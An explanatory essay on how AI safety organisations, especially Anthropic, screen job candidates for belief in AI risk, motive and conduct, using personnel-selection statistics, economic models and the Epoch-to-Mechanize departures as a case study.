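# Screening AI safety hires for mission alignment and belief in AI risk

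## What is screened for, and how a hiring screen is judged

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of the companies and nonprofits that work on it exist because their founders feared such harm, and each must decide whether new staff have to share that fear. Some ask about it in interviews. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives every candidate a culture interview about values and motives. Some nonprofits ask for familiarity with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and from which many early AI safety staff came. An able candidate can be rejected for their answers. Belief screening is the practice of rejecting or preferring candidates for what they believe to be true, apart from their skill.

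AI-risk belief is the view that advanced AI poses a serious chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about dangers including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and systems that operate beyond human control, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. The belief combines several claims. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses that his team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, set out to investigate: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Someone who accepts the first three hypotheses may still doubt that AI will be bad.

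### Four demands under one name

In 2025 three people left Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize, a startup that provides training data to help AI replace human workers. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and some people who worried about AI risk felt betrayed. Chris Leong, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that such organisations need to be more careful about whom they hire. Another commenter replied that "value alignment" means different things to different people, and that employers should work out which elements of it are relevant to the risk they are worried about. The commenter suggested that a strong attraction to money might matter more here than any philosophical view, and Leong agreed.

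*What actually is "value-alignment"?*, by a group writing as ConcernedEAs, had already argued that effective altruists use "value-aligned" as if it meant sharing the goal of doing good, when in practice it means accepting a whole set of views. These include utilitarianism, longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority) and a particular way of thinking about existential risk. One reply called that usage a mistake and defined a value-aligned person as someone who puts some value on benefits to others and thinks that helping more is better than helping less. By that definition, even a socialist who sabotages shipments of foreign aid is value-aligned, provided they sincerely think this is the best way to help and would stop on learning otherwise. Two employers who both advertise for value-aligned candidates could therefore hire very different people if they use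 different definitions.

"Mission alignment", a candidate's commitment to the organisation's stated purpose, has the same looseness. It runs together at least four demands.

The most straightforward thing to screen for is belief that AI may cause a catastrophe. An interviewer can ask, "How likely do you think it is that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and how would it happen?" The answer does not settle how much the candidate cares. David Mathers, a commenter in Leong's thread, considers the existential risk from AI low, but "low" here means something like one in a thousand or more, which Mathers still thinks is very bad. An employer that required a high probability estimate would reject Mathers along with people who find the whole subject silly.

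Motive is separate from belief in AI risk. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), one applicant describes being asked in Anthropic's interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The answer need not reflect how dangerous a candidate thinks AI is, since someone could fear extinction and still mind losing the money a great deal, or think the danger remote and not mind. The sums involved also make it hard to tell whether an answer is honest. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the share price of Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026. Anyone who wants that money has a strong reason to say they don't care about it, and people who joined for the mission now have the money too.

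An employer may care instead about epistemic dispositions, habits of reasoning such as weighing contrary evidence, stating confidence accurately and changing one's mind. It could ask, "What did you once believe firmly about AI and then give up, and what changed your mind?" A convinced candidate and a sceptic can both answer this well. Screening for these habits can conflict with screening for agreement. Yarrow Bouchard asked in Leong's thread how an organisation could forecast artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) if it hired only people committed to the view that it will arrive soon. Bouchard argued that the organisation's forecasts would restate the views it had selected for when hiring.

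The last thing to screen for is conduct, meaning whether a person will keep to certain limits whatever they believe. The natural question for Epoch would have been, "After you leave, would you start a company that speeds up AI using what you learned here?" Bouchard thought Epoch could only accept that staff with different views will act differently, or hire believers and bias its forecasts. Leong, writing as casebash in *casebash's shortform*, proposed a third option in a text that ChatGPT drafted and Leong endorsed in full. The organisation would hire people with a range of views on timelines and risk but require all of them to respect the same limits on high-stakes actions, much as journalists of different politics all refuse bribes from the people they cover.

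One weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that the range of views would still shrink if only people who already worry about AI accepted the limits. A critic in the same thread argued that a weak norm would not stop the next Mechanize, while a strong one would drive away the nonconformists the plan is meant to keep. The objection is serious, but it is a claim about who would agree to the limits, and nobody in the thread offered evidence on that.

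A hypothetical security engineer applying to a safety nonprofit could pass or fail depending on what the interviewer screens for. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand, so she would fail a screen for belief in AI risk. She would pass on motive, because she has already turned down a better-paid job out of a liking for protecting people from attacks. She would also pass on reasoning, because she can name two experimental results that would raise her estimate and say which of them she half expects to see. On conduct, she will keep the organisation's secrets and stop a project on request, but she will not promise never to found a startup, so the result depends on whether that promise has to cover the years after she leaves.

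### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever of these an employer asks about, the interview is a measurement, and it will sort some people wrongly. In *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006) argue that when an employer hires on fit, meaning how well a person's values and goals match the organisation's, fit works as a test and has to meet the same standards as any other employment test.

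Personnel psychologists judge a test with a few simple quantities. The selection ratio is the share of candidates whom the employer hires or passes on to the next stage. The base rate is the share of candidates who have the quality sought, before any screening. A false positive is a candidate who passes the screen and lacks the quality; a false negative has the quality and fails the screen. Lecture slides from the University of Oklahoma, *Personnel Selection*, work through a case of 250 people, with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, as the screen:

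| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 85 | 43 (false negatives) |
| Would not succeed | 23 (false positives) | 99 |

Here the selection ratio is 108 in 250, or 43%. The base rate is 128 in 250, or 51%, so choosing at random would pick people who succeed about half the time. Among those who pass the test, 79% succeed, a gain of nearly 28 percentage points. However, the test also rejects 43 people who would have succeeded.

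A real employer cannot fill in the right-hand column. It finds out how its hires perform, but as Texas Wesleyan University's *Usefulness of Selection Devices* points out, it knows only how many people it rejected, not how many of them it was right to reject. An organisation that never hires sceptics of AI risk therefore cannot learn from its own records how they would have worked out.

Ignoring base rates is most misleading when the behaviour an employer fears is rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 20 of 200 candidates would one day use what they learned against the organisation's purpose. An interview catches half of them and wrongly fails one in five of the others. It then rejects 10 people who would have done harm and 36 who would not, so nearly four in five rejections are mistakes. Among the 154 who pass, the share of bad risks has fallen from 10% to about 6.5%. That may still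 be a good trade if a single betrayal would be ruinous, or if the employer had only five places to fill and would have turned most of the 36 away anyway, but it is a poor trade if good candidates are scarce.

### What a screen gains

A screen's accuracy also has a standard measure, validity, which is the correlation between a hiring measure and a later outcome such as job performance. A validity of 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, and nothing in common use comes near 1. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reanalyzed decades of studies and found that earlier summaries had overstated the validity of most methods by 0.10 to 0.20. Their revised averages are 0.42 for structured interviews (which use set questions and scoring), 0.33 for work samples, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

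These figures are for job performance, and a screen's validity has to be measured separately for each outcome. Answers to a question about extinction might predict whether someone stays, or what they do afterwards, even if they don't predict the quality of that person's code. Leong, writing as casebash, calls it short-sighted to consider only what happens while a person works for you, because the job also gives them skills and standing they can use elsewhere. An employer who accepts this has to judge its interview by outcomes that may be years away, and few employers will have data on them.

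For performance, the arithmetic is short. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, review the standard model, which goes back to work by Hubert Brogden in 1949. Without its money terms it reads:

expected gain = validity × average standing of those selected

The gain in performance and the applicant's standing on the screen are both measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If performance rises in a straight line with the score, people who score one standard deviation above average will on average outperform the typical applicant by a fraction of a standard deviation equal to the screen's validity.

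If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, the average standing depends only on the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants hired. It equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by that ratio. For an employer that takes the top 10%, the height is 0.1755, and 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755. With a validity of 0.3, the expected gain is 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 standard deviations of performance. The average hire would then perform about as well as an applicant at the 70th percentile. A perfect measure would have gained 1.755 standard deviations, so this one achieves 30% of the possible gain.

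The gain depends on both the interview's validity and how selective the screen is. With the same top 10%, an unstructured interview at 0.19 gains 0.33 and a structured one at 0.42 gains 0.74. Fit, whose validity for performance Arthur and colleagues estimate at 0.15, would gain 0.26. Being less selective reduces the gain even more, so a lenient screen cannot do much for average performance, however well the interviewers run it. If four in five candidates pass an interview, their average standing is only 0.35, and a validity of 0.3 yields a gain of about 0.1.

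Cabrera and Raju's full version converts the gain into money by multiplying it by the number of people hired and the dollar value of one standard deviation of performance, then subtracting the cost of testing every applicant. A common rule of thumb is that one standard deviation is worth 40% to 70% of average salary. At a salary of $200,000 and the lower figure, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations is worth roughly $42,000 per hire per year, before the cost of testing ten applicants for each place. The payoff is larger in complex jobs with a lot of freedom, such as research, where good and bad performers differ most.

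Two cautions apply to AI safety in particular. First, the model assumes that the best candidates accept their offers, and Cabrera and Raju cite evidence that they often do not. This is clearly a problem at the leading AI companies. Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, which means that some candidates get several offers and the employers they reject lose their first choice. The true average standing will then fall short of 1.755. Second, the formula gives an average, so it suits the question of whether staff will do good work. The counts of false positives and false negatives are more useful for addressing the fear that one person in a hundred will do something disastrous.

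People disagree about what employers should screen for. Some argue that an organisation founded because of AI risk should require its staff to believe in that risk, because the belief affects what they do when nobody is checking and after they leave. Others argue that employers should hire on skill alone, because a belief requirement excludes talented people and encourages staff to agree with one another. A third view is that employers should test how candidates reason and behave, and hire those who do both well, whatever they conclude about AI.

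## How safety-focused employers screen today

Among employers that treat AI safety as part of their purpose, Anthropic has the best-documented hiring screen. Executives, former staff and applicants have described parts of it, and coaches sell preparation for it. Fore reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026. It can be choosy in ways that a ten-person nonprofit or a government institute cannot, so its screen is a poor guide to what other employers ask.

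### The culture interview

Applicants to Anthropic go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, a report on a May 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek feature. One round is the culture interview, which covers values, worldview and ethical dilemmas. Mills reports that an employee nominated for the task conducts it. A former employee told Mills that interviewers have suggested questions but no full script.

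Interviewers commonly ask candidates to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it. Exponent, a firm that sells interview preparation, says interviewers often frame questions in the negative or ask about decisions the candidate would now handle differently. They may then spend several minutes probing a single answer. In a hypothetical case where a candidate describes reporting a colleague's faulty data, the interviewer might ask how long the candidate waited, who suffered for it, and what the candidate would have done if the manager had said to drop the matter. Interviewers may say there is no right or wrong answer, but Exponent thinks they are still assessing the candidate's values. Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself, according to The Decoder, so praise for the company is probably not enough.

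Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024) that the interview is meant to help candidates learn what the company is like and help the company see how they will work with others. She warned that interviewers without written values to go by tend to hire people they like and who resemble them. She recommends naming the qualities the company wants, deciding how to assess each one, and being as objective as possible.

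The founders did not need such an interview because they had worked together at OpenAI and had years to learn about one another what an interviewer has to find out in an hour or so. In a talk at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) introduces, Amodei called them "sort of pre-selected" for their interest in building a different kind of company.

Amodei recommends something close to a structured interview, which predicts job performance about twice as well as an unstructured one. Anthropic's interview seems to fall between the two, since the questions vary with the interviewer. Anthropic has not published how interviewers score the answers, and scoring matters more than the wording of any one question. If one interviewer fails a candidate for hesitating and another takes hesitation as a sign of honesty, the result depends on the interviewer.

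Anthropic lets candidates use AI to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews unless it tells them otherwise. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) invites candidates to research the company and practise their answers with Claude. One sample prompt asks Claude what Anthropic values in candidates, and another asks for a study guide covering AI safety concepts. Anthropic uses Claude to develop interview questions and transcribe interviews, but not to make hiring decisions.

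### The question about money

The interview's best-known question is about a safety decision that sends the stock to zero, but some applicants told Mills they were asked a milder one about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. These are different tests, because many people who would accept lower revenue would balk at losing everything.

Mills also quotes an anonymous post on Blind, a site where employees discuss their workplaces. The writer had answered honestly that a fall to zero would not make them happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a business that could sustain itself. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is one person's impression, and it does not establish that the answer led to a rejection. It is unclear what a good answer would be, since hardly anyone would be happy to lose their savings. The interviewer could instead ask whether the candidate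 would support the decision.

The scenario has some basis in fact. Fore reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Fore also quotes Amodei's claim that the company has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Staff would have a lot to lose if Anthropic stopped. By one estimate, the stock market launch left 598 employees, not counting the founders, with more than $100 million each. Anyone with that much at stake has a reason to play down the danger, so the company has a reason to look for people who would resist the temptation.

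So far, though, the company's known sacrifices are much smaller than the one candidates have to imagine, so staff have not yet faced a comparable choice. Mills gives two examples. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology without restrictions and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber tasks. Mills doubts that either choice cost the company money overall, since the Claude app reached first place in the US app stores after the military dispute.

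Accounts of when interviewers began asking about the stock appear to conflict, but they can all be true. Two former employees told Mills that the question was not part of the process before, but Mills does not say when they worked there. Posts on Blind place the question in 2025, so some interviewers were asking it by then at the latest. Daniela Amodei says that Anthropic, founded in 2021, has had a culture interview "since day one", but she is talking about the interview, not this question. Since interviewers choose from suggested questions, this one may have no single start date.

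Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls that an Anthropic recruiter asked him in 2022 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and added that all the co-founders had done so. He could not tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. He was writing from memory four years later about one junior job, so his account does not show that every recruit got the same question. If they did, it was a harder test than the stock question, because a pledge, unlike a hypothetical question, commits a person to giving up money.

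By July 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, listed donation matching as an optional benefit. The company would match employees' gifts of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. Mills also reports that Anthropic does not negotiate pay. Candidates who care a lot about money therefore can't show it by haggling, and the culture interview may be the main place where it comes up.

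### What the published values require

Anthropic lists seven values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*:

1. Act for the global good.
2. Hold light and shade.
3. Be good to our users.
4. Ignite a race to the top on safety.
5. Do the simple thing that works.
6. Be helpful, honest, and harmless.
7. Put the mission first.

IGotAnOffer, another preparation firm, says interviewers look for these values in candidates' reasoning. It says candidates need not agree with all of the company's methods but must show that they take the values seriously.

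The second value comes closest to a statement of belief in AI risk. Anthropic uses "shade" to mean understanding how AI could pose unprecedented risks to humanity, and "light" to mean seeing its unprecedented benefits. The value sets no probability, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could easily accept it, but someone who thinks the idea is science fiction could not honestly do so. A person who sees only the danger and wants all AI development to stop would also have trouble accepting it.

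The seventh value is about motive and conduct. Anthropic calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", and the stock question tests whether a candidate would accept that even when doing so is hard for them. Other values have little to do with catastrophe. "Do the simple thing that works" is an engineering rule, and the sixth value is largely about kindness, candour and low ego at work.

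The mission is also broader than preventing extinction. At Stanford, Daniela Amodei defined AI safety as a "radical responsibility" for the technology a company develops. She included preventing chemical and biological weapons and cyberwarfare, as well as child safety, election integrity and user wellbeing. An engineer who has spent ten years protecting children online could be committed to a mission like that without having an opinion about superintelligence.

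Some early staff seem to have joined for reasons other than AI risk. Vendrov recalls a lunch in his first months, when the office held about forty people, at which someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The teammate may still have believed in the risk, but staff did not all share the same motive, even at a company that small.

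When Anthropic's leaders describe the people they hire, they mostly talk about temperament. Daniela Amodei told ABC News that the company looks for great communicators who are kind, compassionate and curious and want to help others (Fortune, 2026). Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool, Claude Code, wants generalists with little ego, and empiricists who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer shows them it is wrong (Burleigh, 2026, *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*). Dario Amodei says he spends 40% to 50% of his time on talent and culture, and that the company turns away candidates who do not fit, however brilliant they are, according to *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Gazete Oksijen, which cites Business Insider. The article lists low ego, teamwork and concern for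 the public good among the things he prefers.

Any employer might want much of this. Burleigh sets Cherny's remarks beside those of executives at other companies, including the head of Olipop, a soda brand, who will not hire people whose egos are bigger than the team's mission. The heads of Wisp and the communications company Twilio are wary of applicants who say "I" too often. If Anthropic rejects a brilliant engineer for arrogance, that should not count as belief screening, because a soda company would do the same.

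Executives' remarks have limited value as evidence, because they are also a form of advertising. A company that did reject people for doubting AI risk would have good reason to talk about kindness instead. The questions that candidates report are better evidence, though they come from few people. Sorted by the kind of demand, with temperament added as a category of its own, they look like this:

| Demand | What Anthropic is reported to ask or look for | Source |
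|---|---|---|
| Belief in AI risk | Questions about worldview; no report of a required probability or timeline | The Decoder |
| Motive | What motivates the candidate; how they would feel if a safety decision wiped out the stock | Anthropic, Mills |
| Reasoning | Critical thinking about the company; learning from data and admitting error | The Decoder, Burleigh |
| Conduct | A past moral quandary and how the candidate handled it; no report of a promise about later jobs | Mills |
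| Temperament | Kindness, low ego, giving and taking difficult feedback | Fortune, Burleigh, Exponent |

On this evidence, Anthropic screens hardest for motive and temperament. Belief in AI risk probably matters indirectly, because a candidate who thinks the danger is imaginary will struggle to explain why a company should ever destroy its own value to avoid it. An interviewer could easily attribute that to a lack of commitment.

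Technical requirements are looser and vary by role. Anthropic said on its careers page in July 2025 that some jobs required machine learning experience, but that many technical staff had arrived with none. About half had worked in the field before, about half had a PhD, and several colleagues had never gone to college. By contrast, Mills describes the culture interview as a requirement for everyone, so even a machine learning expert should be rejected for having the wrong motives. Recruiting from outside the field gives Anthropic more people to choose from, which may partly make up for the candidates it loses through the culture interview.

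### How many strong candidates fail

Coaches often claim that the culture interview is where good engineers fail. Sadikshya writes in *How to Pass the Anthropic Interview Process in 2026 (Stage-by-Stage Guide)* that most people who fail Anthropic's process "are not the weakest coders in the room", and that strong engineers underestimate the non-technical part. The guide cites dozens of clients preparing for Anthropic. Exponent says more cautiously that the culture interview is often the hardest round. Both sell interview preparation, so they benefit when candidates fear this round.

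As The Decoder reports it, the Bloomberg Businessweek feature describes the culture interviews as more intense than those at other companies and says that failing one more or less ends a candidate's chances. This supports a narrower claim about the consequences of failing, since the interviews could be this decisive even if few candidates fail them.

The order of the rounds can also mislead people about why strong candidates fail. Sadikshya describes strong engineers being cut late in the process, after the onsite interviews. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply, 850 fail the technical stages, and 50 of the remaining 150 fail on culture. Nearly all of those 50 are good engineers, because the technical stages have already removed the weaker ones. They make up fewer than 6% of the 900 rejections, and two-thirds of the strong candidates passed. But a coach who works with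 able clients would meet plenty of people like those 50, and might conclude that strong candidates usually fail because of their values. If 120 had failed on culture instead, that conclusion would be right, but the coach would hear much the same stories.

Rejected candidates cannot tell whether their answers about ethics led to the rejection, because they do not learn why they failed. Anthropic said on its careers page that it gives no feedback on interviews, though people may apply again after 12 months. Candidates who have passed hard technical interviews elsewhere may be more inclined to blame a strange conversation about ethics than a mistake in their code.

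Dario Amodei's remark about turning away brilliant people who do not fit confirms that Anthropic loses some strong candidates this way. The company has not published the share of candidates it rejects at the interview, so outsiders cannot work out how much the interview achieves. Suppose its validity for job performance is 0.15, the average Arthur and colleagues found for fit. If four in five candidates pass, the expected gain is about 0.05 standard deviations of performance, which is close to nothing. If only one in five passes, the gain is about 0.21, but the company turns away 80% of the people who reach that round.

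## The case for requiring shared belief in the mission

If interviewing for fit adds so little to average job performance, an employer needs another reason to turn able people away. People who want staff to share the mission point to four features of safety work. Managers often cannot tell how well someone is doing the work, and they have to delegate important decisions. Much of the work is new, so staff cannot copy how other organisations do it. People who leave also take their skills and contacts with them.

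### Work that managers cannot check

A researcher might spend three months looking for signs that a model deceives its users and find none. This could mean that the model doesn't deceive them, or that she avoided the places that were hard to check. Her manager could find out which only by repeating much of the work, so the employer depends on her wanting to know the answer.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) models an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries on a project. The worker's effort, e, is the probability that the project succeeds. The burden of that effort on the worker is e²/2, so each increase is harder than the last. The employer pays a low fixed wage, plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from any money, θ to the worker. Someone who works only for pay has a θ of 0, and someone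 who shares the employer's mission has a higher θ than someone who prefers a different one.

The worker gains b + θ from success, and the effort that best balances this gain against its cost is

e = b + θ

Caring about the mission therefore has the same effect on effort as a bonus, and the employer gets it for free. The employer keeps π − b when the project succeeds, so it picks the bonus that makes (π − b)(b + θ) as large as possible:

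b = (π − θ) / 2

Effort then comes to (π + θ) / 2. A worker who values success more than the employer does gets no bonus. If π is 0.6, a worker with a θ of 0 gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3, while a worker with a θ of 0.3 gets half that bonus and makes an effort of 0.45. The employer's expected return, before the fixed wage, is 0.09 with the first worker and about 0.20 with the second.

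This result holds only while the worker has no good offers elsewhere. The employer has to match good offers, and in the model the worker's effort then depends only on how good those offers are. A committed worker accepts a smaller bonus than an uncommitted one but works no harder. Many AI researchers probably have good offers elsewhere. Their commitment saves the employer money, which matters a great deal to a ten-person nonprofit and much less to a company as rich as Anthropic.

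The model assumes that the employer can see whether the project succeeded, but in safety research it often cannot. If the employer cannot see success, it cannot reward it, so b is 0 and e = θ, and any effort that managers cannot observe has to come from caring about the result. This is a good reason to select on motive when hiring people to look for hidden flaws in models or to decide whether a worrying test result is worth another week of investigation. The argument applies poorly to payroll staff, because late salaries are easy to notice.

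Animal welfare groups have had a similar debate. One participant urged caution about hiring committed people for work that is easy to monitor, and a commenter suggested that such people might do more good in roles where commitment matters more. Someone helping to build an animal welfare venture studio disagreed, arguing that among equally capable candidates, commitment is a plus in any role. They added that people who care about the mission are more willing to challenge bad decisions.

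Besley and Ghatak's model also assumes equal capability, so it doesn't show how much skill an employer should give up to get a more committed worker. It also assumes that employers can see how much each worker cares, which is what a values interview is supposed to find out. There is some evidence for the model's main prediction. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do, and Besley and Ghatak explain this by the stronger motivation of nonprofit staff. But they were explaining a pattern that others had already found, and hospital managers are very different from AI researchers.

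The model requires employees to care about the mission's success, which only sometimes depends on believing in AI risk. If the mission is broad, someone can care about its success without having a view on extinction. On a team that works only on preventing catastrophe, someone who thinks the danger is imaginary gains nothing from success except pay. Even on such a team, a candidate who puts the risk at one in a thousand could care as much as one who puts it at one in five.

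An employer can also raise θ by changing the mission. In an extension of the model, a mission halfway between the employer's ideal and the worker's increases effort and reduces the bonus, but hiring someone who already agrees works better. Anthropic's broad definition of safety may have this effect. In the published version of their paper, Besley and Ghatak (2005) warn that hiring for a close match can also entrench bureaucratic conservatism. Staff who joined for one mission will resist a new one, which is a drawback in a field whose problems change every few months.

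### Delegating to people who agree

An employee who works hard and wants the right result can still make a decision the manager considers wrong. In *Culture Clash*, Van den Steen (2010) treats corporate culture as shared beliefs and values, and analyzes their benefits and drawbacks for a firm. In this theory, people start with different beliefs, so they can disagree about what will work even when they have the same information.

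In a hypothetical example, a manager thinks that one of two approaches to a safety problem will work, and is 70% sure that it is approach A. She expects a 70% chance of success if she gives the problem to an employee who also favours A, and a 30% chance if the employee favours B.

A manager must decide whether to let an employee make a decision for her. If he disagrees with her, delegating lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points. When she is 95% sure that he agrees, the expected loss is 2 points (5% of 40). When she is only 60% sure, it is 16 points. If making the decision herself would take time worth 5 points, she delegates in the first case and decides herself in the second.

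Shared beliefs have several other benefits. She monitors the employee less when they agree, because checking his choices is worth her time only if she expects to overturn some of them. He works harder on A if he thinks it will probably succeed. Neither of them has to spend time lobbying the other. Van den Steen derives all of these effects from shared beliefs, along with faster coordination, more communication and greater satisfaction at work.

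Shared beliefs also lead people to experiment less and collect less information. If the manager favours A and the employee favours B, each has a reason to run a test, because each expects the result to convince the other. If they both favour A, they are more likely to do A without testing it. This is a serious drawback in AI safety, where nobody yet knows which approaches will work, and it may be worse for a forecasting group if hiring believers biases its forecasts.

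Firms may give up too much for shared beliefs. An earlier paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (Van den Steen, 2005), argued that people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions because they trust them to "do the right thing". Judged from outside, firms on average invest too much in this kind of agreement. In the example, the manager counts a choice of B as a loss of 40 points. An outsider who thinks A and B equally likely to work would see no loss and would tell her to delegate to either employee. The manager can't take that view because she judges the employee's beliefs by her own.

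This argument requires shared beliefs as well as shared motives, since the employee who picks B wants the same outcome as the manager. But the relevant belief is about which approach to take, and asking candidates how likely they think catastrophe is is a crude way to find out. Two researchers who both put the risk at 20% might disagree completely about whether to publish a finding that would help rivals build stronger models, and a sceptic might agree with either of them.

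An employee's estimate of AI risk matters directly when they weigh a possible catastrophe against an ordinary cost. Suppose a test gives an ambiguous warning two days before a product launch. An employee who thinks there is a 1% chance that the warning signals a disaster would probably delay, while one who puts the chance at one in a million would not. An employer that wants the launch delayed has good reason to care what that employee believes. Few staff make such decisions, and those who do tend to be senior. Van den Steen predicts that firms will have the most agreement among their more important employees, and that managers will be more selective about early hires. A requirement for all staff is harder to justify on these grounds.

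### When the web designer needs the strategy

Some people in AI safety want support staff to share the strategy too. *Field-Building and Deep Models* is a dialogue on the forum LessWrong between two invented characters. One of them, Albert, wants the field to grow quickly and worries that its organisations hire too many people like themselves. He asks why an office manager, a grant writer or a web designer should have to share anyone's feelings about the fate of humanity.

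Ben replies that the need for shared belief depends on how new the organisation's work is. In a restaurant or a corner shop it doesn't matter. But people who develop a detailed understanding of a new problem end up ten or more steps of reasoning away from everyone else, a gap he calls inferential distance. They make thousands of decisions based on that understanding. Ben thinks a co-founder has to share at least 90% of it, and that every member of the team has to understand the core vision.

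He gives the example of Open Philanthropy, which could not have used a typical hiring manager in its early days because designing the hiring process required knowing what the funder was trying to do. It assessed, for instance, how easily candidates could explain how strongly they held a belief and what had caused it, which few recruiters would think to ask about. In his other examples, a web designer has to imagine who will visit the site and why, and someone organising a workshop for researchers has to know what the workshop is for to decide whether to spend a limited budget on food, travel or comfortable desks.

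All of this requires staff to understand the strategy, but not to believe in it. Ben himself says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, want colleagues who understand their models of the problem and still disagree. Understanding is also easier to teach and test than belief. A web designer who thinks extinction is unlikely can still learn in an afternoon who reads the site. Understanding and belief are harder to separate in a researcher, because few people will spend years mastering a view they think is mistaken.

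Albert's best counterexample is Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who he thinks reached many of the key conclusions independently. A commenter pointed out that even if Russell had fully understood MIRI's thinking and still preferred his own research direction, others couldn't know this, because he had not published a detailed account of how he saw the problem. Colleagues who can't tell which assumptions they share will have trouble building on each other's work.

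Another commenter worried that a close-knit group would lack expertise it needs. Physicists designing an atomic bomb also need explosives experts, and outsiders can't provide that expertise if they don't understand the design. The commenter thought MIRI should be hiring economists, psychologists and solid-state physicists to find the weak points in its thinking, and had seen no sign that it was. A belief requirement would make such people harder to recruit.

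A third commenter suggested that a field needs little variety within each organisation but a lot between them, so that each pursues its approach in depth while the field as a whole tries many. This partly addresses Van den Steen's worry about experimentation, but it works only if the organisations differ on the questions that matter. If all of them require the same belief in AI risk, none will be left to explore whether that belief is wrong.

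The dialogue offers little evidence. Ben relies on advice from Y Combinator, a startup investor, that the first 10 to 20 hires determine whether a company succeeds, and he does not compare organisations that followed it with ones that didn't. As stated, the advice applies to founders and early staff. A company as large as Anthropic has many jobs that resemble jobs elsewhere, and a payroll specialist there can rely on the standard knowledge of the profession.

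### Whom a job empowers

The last argument builds on Leong's response to the departures from Epoch AI that led to the founding of Mechanize. Leong's point was that people keep what a job gives them after they leave. A researcher might stay at a nonprofit for three years and then work elsewhere for thirty, so an employer should ask whether it wants to empower each candidate.

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Open Philanthropy gave the organisation $9 million, by one forum user's count. Many readers took Epoch to be part of the AI safety community because it raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One user who looked at those posts found no specific claim that Epoch was part of that community.

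On 17 April 2025, Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a new company, Mechanize, which would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could automate the entire economy. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the potential market "absurdly large", since workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. They expected explosive growth to bring abundance and much higher standards of living, and wanted it "as soon as possible". The investors included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Epoch shared the announcement from its own account and wished the founders luck.

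Barnett later defended the company on the forum. He argued that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and he saw no predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. He also thought automating software engineering was unlikely to set off a runaway acceleration in AI progress. People who had followed the three founders said the founders had doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and that Barnett had been especially open about it.

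Leong accused the three people who left Epoch of "a massive burning of the commons". Forecasting groups benefit from hiring people with different views, and other researchers benefit from sharing information freely with those groups. Both practices depend on trusting that nobody will use what they learn to speed up AI for profit. Leong expected that funders would find Epoch harder to support after the departures and that safety researchers would be more guarded. If so, the departures would also harm sceptics who had done nothing wrong.

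One reply was that nobody should have been surprised. Jaime Sevilla, who also co-founded Epoch and still worked there, had written that he supported faster AI development on balance and was "not very concerned about violent AI takeover". He worried more about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. On this view, Epoch's leaders had never claimed to be greatly worried about a takeover, and funders should find out what an organisation values before paying for its work.

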